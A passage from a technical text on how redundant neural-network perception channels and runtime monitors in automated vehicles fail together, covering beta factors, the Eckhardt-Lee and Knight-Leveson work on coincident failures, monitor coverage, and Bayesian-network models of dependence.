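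Engineers without failure records can use the scoring checklist in Annex D of IEC 61508-6. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, describe how it works. The engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity, staff competence and environmental testing. Each answer earns points, and the total determines β. The method gives a separate value, β_D, for dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect, so the rate of common-cause failures is

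λ_CC = λ_DU × β + λ_DD × β_D

where λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures. Govardhan Rao and colleagues point out that the standard does not explain how it arrived at the points. They add 33 questions and use a different formula, in which the organisation's safety culture sets the ceiling for β at 10%, 20% or 30%. A judgement about culture can thus change the result by a factor of three.

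### Applying the models to neural networks

All these values describe equipment that broke, jammed, clogged or drifted out of adjustment. The gas and fire detectors in the Norwegian data seem closest to a perception channel, but the failures counted are mostly ones that a functional test reveals. A network's miss would correspond to a detector passing its test and then overlooking an unusual fire, and maintenance notifications are a poor source of such cases.

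The checklist has a similar gap. IEC (2010) describes Annex D of the standard as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures", and the 2025 draft of the next edition keeps that scope (IEC, 2025). Govardhan Rao and colleagues give the example of two cameras that are separated by being placed in different boxes but watch the same event. The separation protects against a leak or a fire in one box, but fog can still affect both cameras. Their extended checklist asks whether the sensors use different physical principles and whether the channels run separately developed software. A camera and a lidar network from two suppliers would earn points on both questions, even if both suppliers had trained on the same recordings and those recordings contained no overturned lorry. The "training" on the list refers to designers and maintenance staff. Diagnostic tests would not help much either, because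 a network that overlooks an obstacle usually raises no alarm.

A network's β also depends on where the vehicle drives. If the vehicle in the running example moves to a region where dense spray is present in 1% of encounters instead of 0.2%, each network's miss probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0026, and the probability that both miss rises from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. β therefore rises from 8% to 15%. An analyst who updated p but kept the old β would calculate about half the true probability that both miss. In a region without spray, β would be close to zero.

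Retraining can raise β too. Suppose that developers halve the misses outside spray but leave those in spray unchanged. Each network then misses 0.0007 of all obstacles instead of 0.001. Joint misses hardly fall, because nearly all of them happen in spray, so β rises to 11%. The model with β fixed at 8% would wrongly predict a 30% fall in joint misses. Joint misses shrink in proportion to p only if retraining reduces misses on difficult inputs as well as easy ones.

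The model can also overestimate the risk of joint failure. A beta factor cannot be negative, so it cannot represent two channels that cover each other's weaknesses, as a camera and a lidar may. An NRC report on reactor models warns that uncertainties in common-cause modelling may sometimes lead to overestimates that affect decisions. If a company applies the same generic β to every design, its engineers get no credit in the analysis for making the channels more different.

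A limited literature search found no beta factor estimated for perception networks. Work on redundant perception tends to name the causes instead. For example, *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) analyses two redundant sensors, each with its own perception algorithm, and includes conditions such as occlusion and traffic density as basic events. Its data do not come from an implemented system.

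The nearest attempt is for conventional software in reactor control systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) groups components that share a coupling factor and gives each group its own β, so one component can belong to several groups. This would suit perception, where two networks may share training data while two sensors share a windscreen. But the method derives β from scored qualitative attributes, on a scale whose limits match published values, so it could not show that a new kind of component shares far more of its failures than older ones do. Idaho National Laboratory has been exploring since 2024 whether operating records can supply such parameters for digital systems, including redundant software that fails together, but Ma and colleagues had no results to report in July 2026.

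Defenders of a rough allowance can argue strongly that multiplying the two miss probabilities without one amounts to assuming a beta factor of zero. If each network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, a β of 0.1% doubles the probability of a joint miss, so anyone who leaves the allowance out is in effect claiming that far fewer than one miss in a thousand has a shared cause. Pump records provide no evidence for that claim, and it is even less plausible for two networks that look at the same road.

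The reply justifies including a β, but not trusting any particular value. A borrowed β is most useful when every plausible value leads to the same decision. In the running example, the hazard rate is ten times the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour at a β of 1% and 85 times the target at 10%, so the design fails either way. The analyst can also calculate the largest β at which the design would meet the target. Even with a separate computer for each channel, this is about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the lowest value in the usual range. No checklist score could support a number that small, so the designers would need direct evidence of how often the two networks miss the same obstacle.

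## Why different networks and their monitors miss the same inputs

A beta factor allows for joint failures without explaining them. The explanation matters for neural networks because two of them can fail together even when a search for shared causes would find nothing. Suppose two companies train detection networks separately, each using its own recordings, design and computers. Both networks miss a pedestrian standing half behind a parked van at dusk. One fails because too few pixels show the person, the other because the van cuts the outline in half. The same input exposes these two different weaknesses, and it would be difficult for almost any network.

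Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, which some hoped would make programs more reliable. Separate teams write N versions of a program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The theory from that period applies to networks with little change.

### Difficulty as a source of dependence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of teams that could each write the same program. For each input x, let d(x) be the fraction of these teams whose program fails on x. Later work calls this fraction the *difficulty* of the input. For obstacle detection, x is an encounter and d(x) is the probability that a network from a randomly chosen team misses the obstacle. Any finished network either misses the obstacle or detects it, so the randomness is in which network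 the team produces.

Now take two teams that work separately. On a given x, each network fails with probability d(x). Neither team influences the other, so

P(both fail on x) = d(x) × d(x) = d(x)²

The vehicle meets many different encounters, and the next step is to average over the operating profile. With E for this average,

P(one network fails) = E[d]

P(both networks fail) = E[d²]

The variance of d is by definition E[d²] − (E[d])², so

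P(both networks fail) = (E[d])² + Var(d)

The first term is the product an analyst calculates at an AND gate for independent failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty across encounters. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all encounters are equally difficult. Teams that work independently produce networks that fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate is not evidence of independence, because the variance can be large compared with the square of a small average.

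Their illustration uses two similar coins tossed under the same condition, which is equally likely to be either of two. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each therefore lands tails half of the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, and therefore that the second also lands tails. In the same way, a miss by the camera network is evidence that the encounter is hard.

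In the running example, suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, and that each network misses 10% of the obstacles in these and none in the rest. Each network still misses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all obstacles. But

P(both miss) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ for independent misses. With the shared computer, the top event has a probability of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. At two obstacles a day, the hazard rate is 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 84 times the target.

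The arithmetic is the same as for spray, but the analyst could name spray and draw it in the fault tree, whereas the hard 1% here may be a mixture of hundreds of rare situations. Redundancy helps less the more narrowly the misses are concentrated. In every row of the next table, each network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000.

| Share of encounters that are hard | Misses in hard encounters | Two networks both miss | Three networks all miss |
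|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all alike) | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2% | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, some obstacles would be missed by every network that could be built by this method, so adding more networks does not help. The rows cannot be distinguished by testing only one network.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case for majority voting, in which no input causes more than one in ten versions to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average failure probability of a version is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

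The formula describes an average over all the pairs that the teams might have produced, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two versions that fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, therefore turned to predicting the reliability of a specific pair. A car maker also installs one specific pair, so although the formula gives a strong reason to expect dependent failures, it doesn't give the joint failure probability needed for that pair's AND gate.

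The difficulty d(x) is easier to estimate for networks than for hand-written programs. For a program, it would require hiring dozens of teams to write separate versions. A network developer can retrain the same design many times from different random starting values and count how many of the resulting networks miss a given obstacle. This estimates the difficulty only for that design and training set, but it would at least reveal obstacles that every retrained network misses.

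### Channels with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that use different methods. Let a(x) be the difficulty of input x for method A, and b(x) its difficulty for method B. The same steps as before lead to

P(both fail) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance replaces the variance. The earlier formula for a shared condition such as spray is the special case with only two levels of difficulty. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

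Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard for the camera network and 1% are hard for the lidar network, though not necessarily the same 1%, and that each network misses 10% of the obstacles in its hard encounters.

| Share of the camera's hard encounters that are also hard for the lidar | Both networks miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% (chance overlap) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0% | 0 |

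If the lidar handles half of the encounters that are hard for the camera, the probability that both miss is only halved. That share would have to be 99% for the probability to fall to the product of the two sensors' individual miss probabilities.

Using different methods is still worthwhile when the covariance is positive. Because (a − b)² cannot be negative, a × b is at most half of a² + b². The probability that both members of a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of that probability for two pairs, one built only with method A and the other only with method B. Littlewood and Miller likewise conclude that diverse methods lower the probability of simultaneous failure.

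Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest that if three or more redundant learned components work independently, their wrong outputs might count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262, which requires no further safety measures for such faults. Designers could aim for this independence by using different kinds of input, or different models, training data and development teams.

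A change reduces the covariance between failures only if it alters which encounters are hard. Different inputs are more likely to do that than a different network on the same input. All networks that read the same ambiguous image share its Bayes error. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) expect only better data collection and preparation to reduce that error. If a camera image barely shows a pedestrian, a second network on the same camera doesn't help, but a lidar network might.

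Designers can also lose diversity they once had. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. The same could happen to two networks if their teams retrain them on missed obstacles collected from the same test drives.

A hard input is likely to make both channels fail, which makes it difficult to divide a safety target between them. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues called this division an open challenge in 2020.

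### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independent development used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a simplified anti-missile program, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

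The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but they did so in 1,255. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

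The published counts also give estimates of both terms in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. A randomly chosen program failed in 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ of the cases, and the square of that is 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. Two randomly chosen programs failed together in 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the cases, about 26 times the squared value, so nearly all the joint failures come from the variance term.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' errors did not cluster by university. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not with limited numerical precision. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task they had found hardest.

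Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not really tested the method because it used classroom programmers and a casual development process. In a UCLA study with stricter rules, they reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Many of their joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided. The reply also cites a later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, that used a development method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics. Its results were also inconsistent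 with independent failures.

The reply is convincing on independence, but redundancy can still reduce failures, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their experiment, a majority of three programs failed in 0.00004 of cases, against 0.0007 for a single program, a reduction of about 17-fold. They limit their conclusion to the one programming problem they studied, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

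One of the critics' objections is even weaker for obstacle detection. Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions produce similar wrong outputs, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. But two networks that miss a pedestrian both report nothing, so their outputs agree whatever caused each miss.

### Counting the errors that networks share

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) reports a small version of the same test on neural networks. The networks recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 10,000 test images, and all of them store each number in only one or two bits. Some are *fully connected*, the simplest layout, in which every unit of a layer receives input from every unit of the layer before. Others are *convolutional*, a layout that detects local patterns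 and is better suited to images.

Doran and Reif published how often two networks agreed on the right digit, which is enough to work out how often both were wrong:

| Pair of networks | Errors of each in 10,000 images | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 160 and 151 | 126 | 2.4 |
| Two convolutional | 42 and 49 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 160 and 42 | 25 | 0.7 |

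The networks in each of the first two rows differ only in the precision of their intermediate values, so a large overlap is expected. In the last row, the convolutional network failed on 42 images. The fully connected network also failed on 25 of them, although it works quite differently, and the second convolutional network failed on 24. The fully connected network's overlap is this large partly because it makes more errors in general. The mixed pair has 37 times as many joint errors as independence would predict, and the convolutional pair has 117 times as many. Changing the architecture did reduce the dependence, but the fully connected network's higher error rate cancelled the benefit.

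The two convolutional networks chose the same wrong digit in 21 of the 24 cases where both misclassified an input, so comparing their answers would have revealed only three of these errors.

Separate training data did not help much either. Doran and Reif split the 60,000 training images into halves, trained one convolutional network on each, and added the two networks' scores. Depending on the precision, the combination made 43 or 50 errors, while a single network of the same kind trained on all the images made between 39 and 49. This is weak evidence for redundancy, since the two networks together did no better than one network with all the data. Doran and Reif regard the result as promising because the combination came close to the single network.

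Rotating the input had more effect. The researchers took the eleven images of the digit 8 that one network had misread and rotated each through a full circle. The network recognised each one at some angle, and ten at about 340°. In use, however, nobody knows which angle is right, and rotation can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

These 2020 results come from very small networks on an easy task and rest on a few dozen errors. Some of the digits may be illegible to anyone. The share of one convolutional network's errors that the other repeated, 57%, is therefore not a suitable figure for a vehicle's fault tree. But the results show that the pattern seen in the Knight-Leveson experiment can also appear in neural networks, and that using a different architecture or a separate training set does not rule it out.

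Researchers often express such overlap as *error consistency*, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the errors overlap only by chance, and 1 means that they coincide completely. If both networks have the same miss probability p, then

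P(both miss) = p² + κ × p × (1 − p)

For rare misses, κ can therefore serve as a beta factor. In the running example with 1% hard encounters, the two networks miss together a hundred times as often as independent networks would, even though their κ of about 0.1 looks close to independence.

Kappa also misleads when one network is much worse than the other. In Doran and Reif's data it is 0.53 for the two convolutional networks and 0.24 for the mixed pair, even though the second network repeats about the same number of the first one's errors in both cases. Kappa is lower for the mixed pair because the weaker network misreads many images that the other reads correctly. For an AND gate, the analyst needs the probability that the second channel misses the obstacle when the first has missed it. Anyone with labelled recordings of the same encounters from both sensors can estimate this by counting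 the misses.

### The monitor as a second channel

Some designers don't add a second network. They add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler program that watches the network or the vehicle during operation and triggers braking if it detects danger. In the fault tree, the monitor belongs under an AND gate with the network, because an accident requires the network to fail and the monitor to stay silent:

P(accident) = P(network fails) × P(monitor silent given that the network has failed)

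The second factor is one minus the monitor's *coverage*. Average accuracy is no substitute for coverage. Suppose the camera network misses 1,000 obstacles in a million encounters and the monitor never reacts. The monitor is correct in the 999,000 encounters where the network detects the obstacle, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but its coverage is zero because it catches none of the 1,000 misses.

A monitor's own detection rate can be almost as misleading. For example, a monitor that searches for obstacles itself could find 99% of them overall but fail in half of the hard 1% of encounters and in about 0.5% of the others. All of the network's misses happen in the hard encounters, so the probability that both miss is 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying their average miss rates would give only 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

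The simplest monitor uses the network's own confidence. Doran and Reif rejected answers when the chosen digit's score was close to the next-best score. This only slightly reduced the number of wrong answers and left more cases undecided. Networks are often confident when they are wrong, and a monitor that relies on the same scores misses those errors.

A monitor's coverage depends on the network it monitors, even when the monitor has independent sensors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network did all the driving, and a monitor with a separate lidar could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same routes until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed every crash with the monitor allowed to brake during the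 last two seconds. They defined coverage as the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented.

They found that further training of the network could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the network's own driving safer while making the vehicle as a whole less safe.

Suppose the network creates two kinds of dangerous situation, and the monitor prevents 99% of accidents in the first kind, such as a large obstacle straight ahead, but only 20% in the second, such as a low object beyond a bend.

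| Per million encounters | Before retraining | Retrained version 1 | Retrained version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations of the first kind | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous situations of the second kind | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Accidents without the monitor | 1,000 | 200 | 220 |
| Accidents with the monitor | 89 | 81 | 97 |
| Coverage | 91% | 60% | 56% |

Version 1 is five times as safe as the original when it drives alone, but with the monitor the vehicle improves by only 9%. Version 2 is also far safer alone, but with the monitor it makes the vehicle less safe. An engineer who kept the old coverage of 91% would predict about 20 accidents for version 2 instead of 97. The monitor has not changed, but retraining has removed mostly the situations that the monitor could handle.

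Terrosi and colleagues therefore call it "illusory" to test the network and the monitor separately and multiply the results. Each retraining requires measuring the monitor's coverage again on the new network's failures. This becomes harder as the network improves, because there are fewer failures to test on.

The study shows that the effect can occur but does not measure how common it is. The simulated driver was at an early stage of training and crashed often, and the replay method left out accidents that a monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily. Retraining can raise the beta factor of two redundant networks in the same way.

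In Morikawa and Matsubara's monitoring concept, the network no longer counts as safety-related if an analysis of common causes and cascading failures establishes that the monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor then takes over the network's safety requirements. Such an analysis can confirm that the two have separate power supplies and computers, but it would not show that the monitor's lidar has trouble detecting the same low objects as the network.

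### Joint failures of perception and driving policy

A detection channel and the software that acts on its output can also fail on the same occasion. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model this for a car on multi-lane roads. The car moves at random between eight states, each specifying whether it is driving fast or slow, whether it is at an intersection or on open road, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. They estimated most of the transition rates from recordings of human drivers.

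In this model, perception either detects a hazard as soon as it appears or misses it for a while. The driving policy, which includes any safety monitors, has a higher failure rate after late detection than after timely detection. This is the right structure for dependent failures because it uses a separate policy failure rate for each case instead of multiplying the average failure rates of perception and the policy.

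In the experiments that combined both kinds of failure, perception overlooked between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 hazards. The policy's failure rate was 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000 after timely detection and as high as 1 in 1,000 after late detection. The higher rates after late detection made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues explain that an accident after late detection requires perception and the policy to fail on the same hazard, and treat the result as an example of defence in depth.

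This result depends largely on the assumed failure rates. Even in the most extreme combination, late detections are 1 in 10,000 and raise the policy's failure rate a hundredfold, so they add only about 1% to the total. If perception overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000 and the policy's failure rate rose 10,000-fold, late detections would contribute ten times as much as all the timely ones. Popov and colleagues chose these rates rather than measuring them, and they describe even 1 in 1,000 as very optimistic for perception. The experiments also assume that the car eventually detects every overlooked hazard and that no accident happens before it does. They therefore exclude the running example's top event, in which the vehicle never reacts to the obstacle.

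The same model gives perception more weight under other settings. If every overlooked hazard may lead to an accident and perception overlooks 1 in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of continuous driving, is 0.001. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability is 0.012. The paper's figures differ by a factor of 12, although it calls the difference two orders of magnitude. The model is most useful for identifying which conditional probabilities matter enough to measure.

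### A monitor that uses the network's output

A monitor can avoid the network's weak points by working on a different principle. Perception Simplex, an earlier design from the University of Illinois and its partners, uses a conventional lidar program without machine learning. Its developers proved that, if the lidar works and the obstacles are stationary, the program detects every obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the network misses such an obstacle, the program stops the car. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the monitor's difficulty is zero for all obstacles within its proven range, so it cannot share the network's misses there.

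The monitor often brakes unnecessarily, though, because it has no lane information and stops for objects beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor the network's lane detection. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. In simulations where the network missed an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 with the original monitor. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never collided with it under either design, but always did with the network alone.

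A monitor normally may not rely on the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that it can safely use one of that component's functions if the function is "independent" of obstacle detection, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Lane detection qualifies, but a preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one error there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

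This differs from the independence that an AND gate requires. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that lane and obstacle detection work on the same sensor data, and in their test system one network produces both. Low sun on a wet road could make the network get the lanes wrong and miss the obstacle at the same time, even though neither output feeds the other. The proof covers cases where the network misses an obstacle but detects the lanes correctly. A fault tree also needs the probability that the lanes are wrong when the network has missed an obstacle, which remains an open question.

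The paper does include a formula for that case. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to unsafe driving by itself, f₂ the probability that an unchecked miss does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. If both errors are present, the probability of unsafe driving is

- f₁ with the original monitor
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the monitor that uses the lanes
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a monitor

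Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and argue that a car with wrong lane data is in danger anyway. But the size of the added risk depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 1 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

How much this matters again depends on how often the errors overlap. Suppose the network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and gets the lanes wrong in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the two errors were independent, they would coincide in 1 encounter in a million, and using lane data would add only 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of unsafe driving. If the lanes are wrong in a tenth of the encounters with a missed obstacle, using lane data adds 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than twenty times the original result for the whole running example.

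## Modelling dependence with Bayesian networks

To include spray in the running example's fault tree, the analyst had to split each neural network's misses into two events and repeat the spray event in both branches. Adding a second condition, such as darkness, would give four combinations of conditions, and a third would give eight. A *Bayesian network*, which is unrelated to a neural network, stores the same information more compactly. It is a directed graph in which each node is a random variable and arrows normally lead from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents.

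### Converting a fault tree

Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, set out the conversion rule. Each basic event becomes a root variable, which has no parents and keeps the event's probability. Each gate becomes a variable whose parents are the gate's inputs and whose table contains only zeros and ones. In the running example, the OR gate of the camera channel becomes this table:

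| Camera network misses (C) | Shared computer fault (S) | Probability that the camera channel reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The table for the lidar channel has L in place of C. The table for the AND gate has a 1 only where both channels report nothing.

The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

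P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

Adding these products over all combinations with no braking gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, as before. The computer is a single variable with an arrow to each channel, so the analyst doesn't need Boolean algebra to merge the two copies of S.

The conversion adds no knowledge, however. C, L and S have no arrows between them, so the Bayesian network still treats them as independent.

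### What the graph can represent

To include spray, the analyst adds a root variable W with arrows to C and L. Each miss then has a probability of 0.2 in spray and about 0.0006 without it. The calculation gives a top-event probability of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the fault tree with inhibit gates.

Variables can have more than two states, which makes the probability tables longer without changing the graph's structure. If W can be "none", "thin" or "thick", with the values from the earlier example of varying spray, the probability of the top event rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

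Causes can also depend on each other. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which a vehicle detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery. Late detection therefore tends to coincide with long braking distances, and an analyst who treats the two as independent may underestimate the risk. A Bayesian network represents this dependence with arrows from rain to both late detection and long braking distances.

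A Bayesian network can model imperfect gates. Suppose the braking software ignores one in 10,000 reports that come from only one channel. The analyst replaces the zero in the AND gate's probability table with 0.0001 wherever exactly one channel fails to report, which adds about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of the top event.

Bayes' theorem also allows the same tables to be used to infer causes from effects. Suppose, in the two-state version of spray, that an investigator learns only that the vehicle failed to brake for an obstacle. The probability of spray rises from 0.2% to 98%, and that of a computer fault from one in a million to 1.2%. If the investigator instead learns only that the camera network missed the obstacle, the probability of spray is 40%, and the probability that the lidar network missed it too is 8%.

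If the investigator also knows that there was spray, the lidar network's miss probability is 20%, whether or not the camera network missed the obstacle. A Bayesian network assumes this *conditional independence* in place of full independence. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, only the variable's own effects can provide more information about it. This assumption is weaker than the fault tree's, but it fails if the spray varies in thickness, because a miss by the camera network is then a sign of thick spray. The three-state version of W fixes this, as long as nothing else affects both networks when the spray is thick.

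### Two sensors and four triggering conditions

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) compare a fault tree with a Bayesian network in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. They invented the data to resemble a real perception system with two redundant sensors. Sensor 1 misses more objects when they are small or occluded, and sensor 2 when they are far away or traffic is dense. In the fault tree, these four triggering conditions are independent. In the Bayesian network, occlusion depends on object size and traffic density, so traffic density affects both sensors.

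The published tables contain enough information to calculate how often both sensors miss an object:

| Traffic density | Share of cases | Sensor 1 misses | Sensor 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1.63% | 2.48% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average | 30% | 1.47% | 0.45% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low | 30% | 1.37% | 0.30% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 1.50% | 1.22% | 1.93 × 10⁻⁴ |

The product of the two average miss rates is 1.83 × 10⁻⁴, so the dependence raises the probability of a joint miss by only 6%. Dense traffic makes sensor 2 miss eight times as many objects as light traffic does, but it affects sensor 1 only slightly, and only through occlusion.

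This small gap does not show that real sensors are nearly independent, because a Bayesian network contains only the dependence that its designers put in. This model has no arrow from distance to sensor 1, although most sensors have more trouble with distant objects. If sensor 1 missed far objects five times as often as close ones, with the same average miss rate, the fraction of objects missed by both sensors would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1.8 times the product of their miss rates.

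The fusion step is an imperfect AND gate that misses 95% of the objects both sensors miss and 1 in 10,000 of those only one sensor misses. The fused system therefore misses 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ of all objects, so the imperfect gate happens to cancel most of the effect of the dependence.

Engineers use *importance measures* to decide which cause to tackle first. *Birnbaum importance* is the change in the top event's probability per unit change in a cause's probability. *Risk reduction worth* is the top event's probability divided by the probability it would have if the cause never occurred.

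| Triggering condition | Birnbaum, fault tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum, Bayesian network (× 10⁻⁴) | Risk reduction worth, fault tree | Risk reduction worth, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Object distance | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |
| Traffic density | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| Object size | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |

Ranked by Birnbaum importance, occlusion moves from third in the fault tree to first in the Bayesian network, and object size drops from second to last. The infinite values come from the strict logic of the fault tree, in which sensor 2 misses an object only when traffic is dense and the object is distant. In the Bayesian network, sensor 2 still misses 0.3% of objects in light traffic, which is more believable.

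Occlusion ranks first partly because occluded objects are more common in dense traffic, which also makes sensor 2 miss objects. Occlusion therefore looks more harmful than it is. Gansch and colleagues call this *confounding*. It cannot arise in a fault tree with independent basic events, where a cause is correlated with the top event only through its own effect on that event.

### When a correlation suggests the wrong fix

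Confounding matters when engineers change the system. Gansch and colleagues illustrate this with a camera network that misses 5.5% of objects. The weather affects the brightness of the scene and also directly affects the miss rate. The engineers can adjust image brightness before the network receives the images and want to know which level is best.

They could compare the miss rates in dark, medium and bright scenes. But bright scenes are mostly sunny, and the network misses fewer objects in sunshine anyway. The comparison they need is an *intervention*, written do(brightness = high). In the graph, an intervention sets a variable to a value and deletes the arrows leading into it, so the mix of weather stays as it was. The published tables give both comparisons:

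| Brightness | Miss rate in scenes observed at this level | Miss rate if every scene is set to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

Scenes with high brightness have the lowest observed miss rate, but high brightness is the worst choice of intervention. A correction that brightens images raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one that shifts them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

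The effects are small and the data are invented, but the mistake is easy to make with real recordings. The calculation also assumes that the neural network responds to an artificially brightened image as it does to a bright scene, which engineers would have to test.

The same distinction applies to occlusion in the two-sensor example. Misses are 2.49 times as frequent overall as in scenes without occlusion. Removing all occlusion by intervention would reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97, because the dense traffic would remain.

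To calculate the effect of an intervention, the analyst needs arrows that point from cause to effect. For ordinary probabilities, a graph with some arrows reversed can work equally well, because it can describe the same joint distribution. Data alone often cannot determine the direction of the arrows, so Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw them and to estimate the probabilities from data.

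### BMW's framework for a Level 3 system

BMW used Bayesian networks in the development and approval of its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. Werling and colleagues published the framework in March 2025. They caution that they made their examples somewhat less realistic for clarity, particularly in the numbers, so the figures below do not describe the actual car.

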